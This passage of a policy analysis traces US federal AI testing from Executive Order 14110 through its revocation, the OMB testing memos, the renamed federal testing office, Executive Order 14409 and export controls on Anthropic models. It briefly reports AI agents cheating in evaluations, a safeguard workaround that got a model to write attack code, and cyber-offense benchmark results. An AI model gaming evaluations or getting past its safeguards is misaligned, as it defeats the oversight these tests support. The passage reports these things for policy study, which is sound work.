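The lower bound was zero because the threshold, in the Bureau's words, "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". There is no public evidence that any model released while the order was in force crossed it, though a company could have reported one confidentially. The order therefore covered few, if any, finished models when it was revoked. The duty also applied to planned training, so companies preparing larger models still had to report.

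The rule never became final. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* as not finalised, based on a copy from 15 November, and no final version followed in the nine weeks before Biden left office.

### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Order 14110 is the 59th of 78 items on the new order's list of revocations. In the opening paragraph, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. The new order states that it does not impair any authority that the law grants to a department, so Commerce kept its delegated power under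 the Defense Production Act and lost only the instruction to use it on AI developers. The new order did not require Commerce to discard what companies had already submitted.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Section 5, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), required three presidential advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any such actions, or propose doing so, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump separately gave the budget office 60 days to revise two of its memos "as necessary".

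The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in the National Law Review (*The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025) that it was unclear how much of the work begun under the old order should stop or had already stopped. Order 14179 did not require the advisers to publish their findings, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the review ended. The fate of the main testing provisions is clearer.

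| Fate | Provision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | Duty to report large models, red-team results and computing clusters | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Lapsed unfinished | Commerce's proposed rule on quarterly reports | Commerce never issued a final version |
| Continued | Commerce's information-gathering power under the Defense Production Act | The revocation left it intact |
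| Continued | Federal work on testing methods | NIST published new drafts in 2026, and the federal testing office carried on under new names |
| Rewritten | Testing rules for the government's own AI (M-24-10) | M-25-21 replaced them on 3 April 2025 |
| Rewritten | Rules for buying AI (M-24-18) | M-25-22 replaced them on the same day |

### Testing the government's own AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for federal agencies. It issued its first AI memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under the number M-24-10. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced it. Both memos require agencies to check whether an AI system works acceptably for its intended purpose, but neither requires anyone to check whether the underlying model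 could help build a weapon. They therefore resemble the mandates for frontier models but cover particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

The two OMB memos also define coverage differently, by what happens to people when a system is wrong. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), Friedler and Selbst point out that neither memo excludes a system for being too simple. One covered system at the Department of Veterans Affairs estimates patients' health risks with logistic regression, a statistical method that needs a tiny fraction of the computing a language model does.

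| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category, "high-impact", with largely the same uses |
| Presumed to be covered | Includes election systems and many uses in education | Leaves both out |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
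| If the agency does not comply | It must stop using the AI | It must stop using the AI |

Friedler and Selbst classify pre-deployment testing as a strict requirement in both memos, unlike public consultation, which agencies must carry out only where appropriate. The 2025 clause requires the agency to run tests and prepare a plan for reducing risks, both reflecting the results it expects in real use. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it must either query the system and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The clause sets no pass mark, and the vendor runs the test under the second method.

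M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilots once the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the testing rules.

When the White House (2025) announced the new memos, it quoted an official who said they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The complaint had some basis, since the Federation of American Scientists had found the layers of federal AI guidance difficult for agencies and vendors to navigate. But the changes were smaller than the announcement implied. Friedler and Selbst call the continuity the most striking thing about the replacement, and say the two largest changes are a more explicit focus on managing risk and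 a lower priority for bias and equity. Friedler worked in Biden's White House science office and contributed to the first memo, so she has some interest in finding that it lasted. But the text of M-25-21 supports her on testing, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also finds that agencies must still test high-impact systems before deployment.

AGORA correctly marks M-24-10 as defunct, but most of the memo's testing regime is still in force under another number, so a count of surviving documents would leave it out.

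The two memos have similar wording, but the second set a later deadline. Agencies had to meet the first memo's requirements by 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office. In April 2025, OMB gave them 365 days to document that they had put the new practices in place, which moved the deadline back by sixteen months. The memos don't record how many systems agencies tested in that time, so the rule's legal force is much easier to establish than how much testing it produced.

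### How much the statutes explain

Congress had specifically mandated the memos, unlike the reporting duty. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the requirement and added that the guidance should draw on an executive order from Trump's first term. OMB acknowledges in a footnote to M-25-21 that the 2020 Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". The memo also cites that Act in requiring agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. Revoking Biden's order therefore did not end OMB's duty to issue guidance.

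The 2020 Act alone could have led to much weaker guidance. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, the Act called for guidance to reduce bias and "any unintended consequences" of government AI, and a page of general advice might have met that requirement. The demand for binding minimum practices came from section 10.1 of Biden's order, and OMB made pre-deployment testing one of those practices.

The statute had not achieved much alone, either. More than three years after the 2020 Act, OMB still had not issued the guidance. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days, and it issued M-24-10 on the last day. The order set the deadline and much of the content, but the statute still required the next administration to have some memo on the subject.

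That administration probably kept the testing clause more for practical reasons than because of the statute, though the statute did require OMB to address the subject. Friedler and Selbst argue that a large government needs documents of this kind to function. The rules have to be specific enough for an official to follow and general enough to cover uses from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. By 2025 agencies had chief AI officers and, in the larger ones, governance boards whose work depended on such rules. A government that buys software also has an interest in knowing whether it works.

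### Legal form, or too little time and too few supporters

The reporting duty ended when one line in a list of 78 revocations cancelled the executive order that created it, which fits the prediction from studies of executive orders. Such a line could not have repealed a statute, and this is the best evidence that the duty ended because it rested on an executive order.

A finished regulation might not have saved the duty. Commerce published a different AI regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the new administration did not apply it. The rule limited exports of advanced chips and of the weights of models above a compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* compares the threshold approach to the one in Biden's order. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind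 it. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the responsible under secretary told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Commerce withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026, as Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported.

The comparison is imperfect because export limits threatened chip sales around the world, while the reporting rule would have required only some staff time at a few companies. An administration might have stopped the export limits and left the reporting rule alone. The case shows only that publishing a final rule does not guarantee it will survive.

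The second reading is that the duty had too little time and too few supporters. The Bureau took 317 of the order's 448 days to propose its rule, leaving 131 to finish it. Hardly any model was large enough to fall under the duty, so it had little chance to become routine. But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because M-24-10 was even newer, at less than ten months old when Trump took office, and most of its testing regime survived.

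Lack of support is a more persuasive explanation. The reports were confidential, so no researchers, journalists or customers had come to rely on them, and the companies that filed them got no obvious benefit. By contrast, every large department had officials whose jobs involved carrying out the agency rules. Biden's order was also a partisan target before the 2024 election, and the Republican platform that July promised to repeal it.

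The documents show that the legal power to collect the reports outlived the order, so Commerce could still have asked for them after the revocation. They also show that the administration did not object to every compulsory test, because it imposed one on its own agencies. They don't show what it would have done with a finished reporting rule, what companies asked for in private, or whether anyone around Trump objected to section 4.2 in particular. Neither of the January 2025 orders mentions red-teaming or reporting, so the duty may have been revoked only because it was part of an order that Republicans disliked for other reasons. The same administration later wanted developers' models tested, as the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 shows, although models had become much more capable by then.

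Trump could end the reporting duty immediately because it rested on an executive order. That does not explain why he wanted to, since an administration that valued the reports could have kept collecting them under the Defense Production Act.

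## The federal testing office and its agreements with companies

The federal testing office stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department set up the office within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The order assigned NIST work that the institute took on, including guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. The revocation ended those assignments, but the office kept its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

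By late 2026 the federal testing office had agreements with five companies, but it had no permanent director, and White House officials were taking over more of its management. Most of the damage to the office came in 2026, more than a year after the change of president and just as the administration was becoming more interested in testing.

### From safety to security

The institute at first took a broad view of risk. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said in March 2024 that it aimed to reduce the risks of AI models, with a focus on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute also worked with allied governments to give companies similar conditions in different countries.

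In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The office's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its current tasks.

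| | AI Safety Institute (2023) | CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the risks of AI models | Promote innovation and keep AI systems secure | Help industry harness and secure "SI" systems |
| Dangers named | Model risks in general, and synthetic content that passes as real | Cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons | The same, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
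| Dealings with developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied governments | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of international standards | The same |

The current list of tasks does not include the word "safety," but the change for frontier models is smaller than that omission suggests. Of the dangerous abilities named in Biden's order, the list still covers cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons. It omits nuclear and radiological weapons and the evasion of human control, but the office could still study them because the list introduces its examples with "such as." The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems.

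In practice, the office's research is a little broader. Its blog includes a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem that affects American models as much as foreign ones.

### How an agreement works

A developer that signs an agreement lets the office examine its models before and after public release. The developer often supplies a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the office convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The office then shares its findings, and the developer decides whether to change anything. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements".

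The office cannot delay a launch. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to its staff. The government can stop a release by other means. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The office appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the test results had little influence on it.

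In July 2026 the office joined the UK institute in testing Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

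In a second test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models, tested with their system-level safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

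To compare models across many tests, the office places them on a single scale. A lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(d/400).

If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model scoring 200 points higher solves it about 76% of the time (about 3.2 to 1), and one scoring 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). The score depends on which tasks are used to calculate it. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'.

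### From two companies to five

The office announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. NIST's announcement of the renegotiation does not specify which terms changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government lost or gained access.

The same announcement, on 5 May 2026, introduced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These extended coverage to most of the leading American developers, though the announcement did not name Meta. It also gave the total of more than 40 completed evaluations, an average of about two a month if the office did them all after August 2024. That total seems to include tests done after release as well as before it, so the number of pre-deployment tests could be much lower.

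When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a document describing the testing. According to Transformer, both documents list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the American office found, though the American office may have reported some in confidence.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without giving a reason. Reuters journalists first found an error message at the page's address and then a redirect to the office's home page, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. An email bulletin from NIST still contains the announcement's opening paragraphs. In July, two sources told Transformer that the office was still testing frontier models.

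### A small budget and three directors in four months

The office's budget is small by the standards of the industry it tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on the UK institute. Transformer puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the American office had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

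The office had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials decided on someone else. The Associated Press says Burns was hired and then fired. Transformer says the White House stepped in four days after Burns started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

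Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the post was still empty.

Burns's departure may make the post harder to fill, whatever the reason for it. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for a company that builds them, and the next candidate may wonder which former employers the White House will accept.

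### What the public still sees

Until June 2026 the office regularly published evaluations of Chinese models. Two covered models from DeepSeek, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered an earlier model in the Kimi series. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the office to pause its public reports while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, adds that testing inside the government was expected to continue.

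Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the office publish as much of its research as possible. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses away from insecure Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick questions about the missing reports and the changes of director.

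The office has published some research since June, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, came out on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. But some kinds of finding no longer appear. The AI Action Plan had told the office to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cites reports that it no longer publishes these findings, and NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, safeguards and security but doesn't mention censorship.

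American models appear in the July reports mainly for comparison. The public therefore learns most about Chinese models, which the five agreements do not cover, and little about what the office finds in unreleased models that American companies give it.

### Closer to the White House

White House officials began to share control of the office in the spring of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that around April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to have three of the office's senior officials report to the two men. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials, that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

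Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit technology companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, argues that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A White House official told The Information that the move was prompted by poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the office's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Others told the Associated Press that the office might gain prominence and perhaps money.

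The argument that the office would gain influence has some force, because it had little when the government restricted Mythos and Fable. The office would also give up little independence. Answering to the Commerce Secretary did not protect it when the White House reportedly removed one director and halted its reports. The greater risk is to publication. Cairncross helped to stop the reports and would now supervise some of the people responsible for them, so the office could easily gain influence on policy but publish less.

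### A bill to write the office into law

Congress could make the office more durable by establishing it in statute. On 18 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would do this by amending a 2020 law on AI research. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. A week later the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill. The bill would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

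The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, but Congress would still have to provide the money through annual spending laws. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, removing a cap on how many technical experts the office could hire.

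The bill would codify the office but keep its evaluations voluntary and confidential. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* notes that the bill would also shield what companies share from public disclosure and from use by regulators. That might encourage developers to be candid with the testers, but it would also write much of the present secrecy into law. Based on Lewis's estimates for American agencies, a statute might halve the risk that a later government closes the office. It would do much less to stop officials from choosing a compliant director or ignoring the results.

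The bill also calls for a study of whether the office should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. A broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have the office license private auditors of AI models. But it would preempt many state AI laws, which most Democrats would not accept.

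The full House had not voted on the AI Security and Innovation Act by late August 2026, when PolicyRisk still listed it as "In Committee". That is the latest status on record. In late November the office was using the name CAISSI, which differs from the name in the bill. If the House and Senate do not both pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

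### The five points applied

| Point | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, the first two on new terms |
| Testing activity | Early tests, some of them with the UK institute | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 |
| Coverage | Two companies, a broad range of risks | Five companies, mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks |
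| Publication of results | Guidance for developers, announcements of joint tests | Reports on Chinese models in July 2026, under reported White House limits |
| Consequences for non-compliance | None | None |

The change of president in January 2025 did little harm on any of the five points. The agreements had always been voluntary, so there was no legal force and there were no consequences to weaken. The amount of testing and the number of companies taking part both grew. The limits on publication came nearly seventeen months into Trump's term, when officials had become alarmed by what new models could do. The administration took more control of the office as the test results became more important to it, much as Swedish governments reorganised agencies to regain control of them.

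The office has survived by Lewis's definition, because it has stayed in NIST and continued to test models despite two name changes. A researcher who recorded only whether the office survived would therefore miss nearly everything that happened to it in 2026.

### Why the office outlived the order

The office was useful to the parts of government concerned with security because its staff could measure how well a model attacks computer networks and compare Chinese models with American ones. Both interested an administration focused on competition with China. But the office could still be replaced. Executive Order 14409 assigned the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test of cyber abilities, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought a new group would repeat CAISI's work.

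Companies also wanted to keep the office. Three more developers voluntarily signed agreements with it in May 2026, and OpenAI asked for it to be strengthened the following month. Developers that signed got advice from government specialists and a main point of contact in Washington, and they could still release their models on schedule. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat an office that could delay their releases.

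Being part of NIST also helped the office survive, because NIST had its own staff, budget and legal basis before the institute existed. Lutnick could change the office's name and priorities without closing it, and when Fall left, the head of NIST could step in. A separate body created for Biden's AI policy would have been a more obvious target.

These explanations fit the history equally well, and the office had all three advantages throughout. It was also inexpensive, and increasingly dangerous models would have given any administration a reason to keep people who could test them. The case shows that a testing office can survive a hostile change of government without its own statute. But it is impossible to tell from this case which advantage mattered most, because the United States had no second office of this kind that lacked one of them.

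## How the Trump administration returned to pre-release testing in 2026

For the first fifteen months of Donald Trump's second term, the federal testing office examined unreleased models under voluntary agreements, with little attention from the White House. The White House became more involved in the spring of 2026, when companies built models that could break into computer systems largely unaided. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models, and the company had to withdraw them.

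### The spring alarm

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company did not release it to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. When Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more, the White House objected. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK institute, but the US government paid less attention to how OpenAI widened access to it.

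In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. On 5 May the federal testing office announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

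Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted its testing office to keep the lead, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos.

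### A signing called off with three hours' notice

By 20 May the White House had a text of the order and had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

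David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called that morning to argue against signing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, made similar calls. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the scheme.

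Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that it had drawbacks. A developer that took part would release its models later than one that did not. The testing office might also struggle to keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. But they argue that if there were no order, officials would still seek access to new models, through private channels and on terms that varied from case to case.

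Days before the planned ceremony, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to go further than the draft and make testing compulsory. Trump signed a revised order twelve days after cancelling the first. The most visible change was that the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported.

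### What section 3 provides

Much of the order is about protecting the government's own computer systems. The provisions on testing models are in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That section gave three bodies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework for developers: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST.

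The benchmark is classified and measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

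Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access, on agreed confidentiality and security terms, for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also jointly choose which trusted partners get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Section 3 does not require officials to run any particular test during those 30 days, and a bad result has no set consequence.

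The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the final decision on coverage rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because these centres do not depend on money from AI developers. The secrecy also makes durability harder to judge, because a later NSA director could raise the threshold until it covered hardly any models and the public would have no way of knowing.

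Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause was already in the draft that Trump declined to sign. It does not forbid licensing under another law, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government for ignoring section 3(c).

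### When the 30 days end

The order counts the 30 days back from the day when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this correct end point, but news reports commonly described the 30 days as a period before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, wrote that companies would give early access "for 30 days prior to publication". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also counted back from public release.

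The government's review period can be much shorter than the time between its first access to a model and public release, because trusted partners may have the model for weeks or months before the public does. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March, and to the public on 15 May. The review period under the order is 30 days, but the government gets the model 75 days before the public. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and public release, so that gap could also be a single day.

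Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. The wording does not cover a company that releases a model to the public without first giving partners access.

The reduction from 90 days to 30 may therefore be smaller than it looks. Press accounts of the May draft counted the 90 days back from public release, while the final order counts the 30 days back from an earlier event. In the example above, the government would have had the model for only 15 fewer days than under the draft.

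### The orders of 2023 and 2026

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | A classified threshold for hacking ability, decided by the NSA director |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
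| Legal force | Binding duty to report to Commerce | Voluntary for developers, binding on agencies |
| Who tests | Developers, who report their results | Government agencies, on models that developers choose to share |
| What is published | NIST's guidance on testing, but not companies' reports | Neither the benchmark nor the threshold |

The new order covers fewer dangers than the old one and requires nothing of developers, but it could produce better testing. Agencies with access to a model can test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's reports, and a threshold based on a model's abilities can catch dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss.

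The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new funding. Biological weapons are an obvious omission, since officials were worried about them as well as hacking. Government tests for biological risk still depend on the federal testing office's voluntary agreements.

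### A framework the public cannot read

Two days after the 1 August deadline, a White House official told the press that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents. Outside experts had expected to read the framework because Section 3 classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as answering that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

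On 4 August the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they had not seen the details of the framework before the meeting. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way. Companies that were not invited would have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to take part.

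Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that only participating companies would see the details. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology, as Forlini reported. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, because a published list of hacking tests might help attackers and would let developers train models to pass them. Secrecy is harder to defend for rules on confidentiality, deadlines and the choice of partners.

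The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The latest evidence of its status is from 9 October, when the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners. There is no public count of the models that agencies have reviewed under the framework.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Clayton's appointment continued the move of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies, which began when the order let the NSA director decide what it covered.

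### Export controls used against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

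The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Administration officials called Anthropic reckless and said it had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

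Anthropic disputed this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround, and that other public models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the researchers' technique had led the model to produce attack code for one flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the reported technique gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence.

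Commerce's letter relied on two existing powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Separate regulations let it tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Such letters are fairly common in the semiconductor trade and do not require a public rule, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

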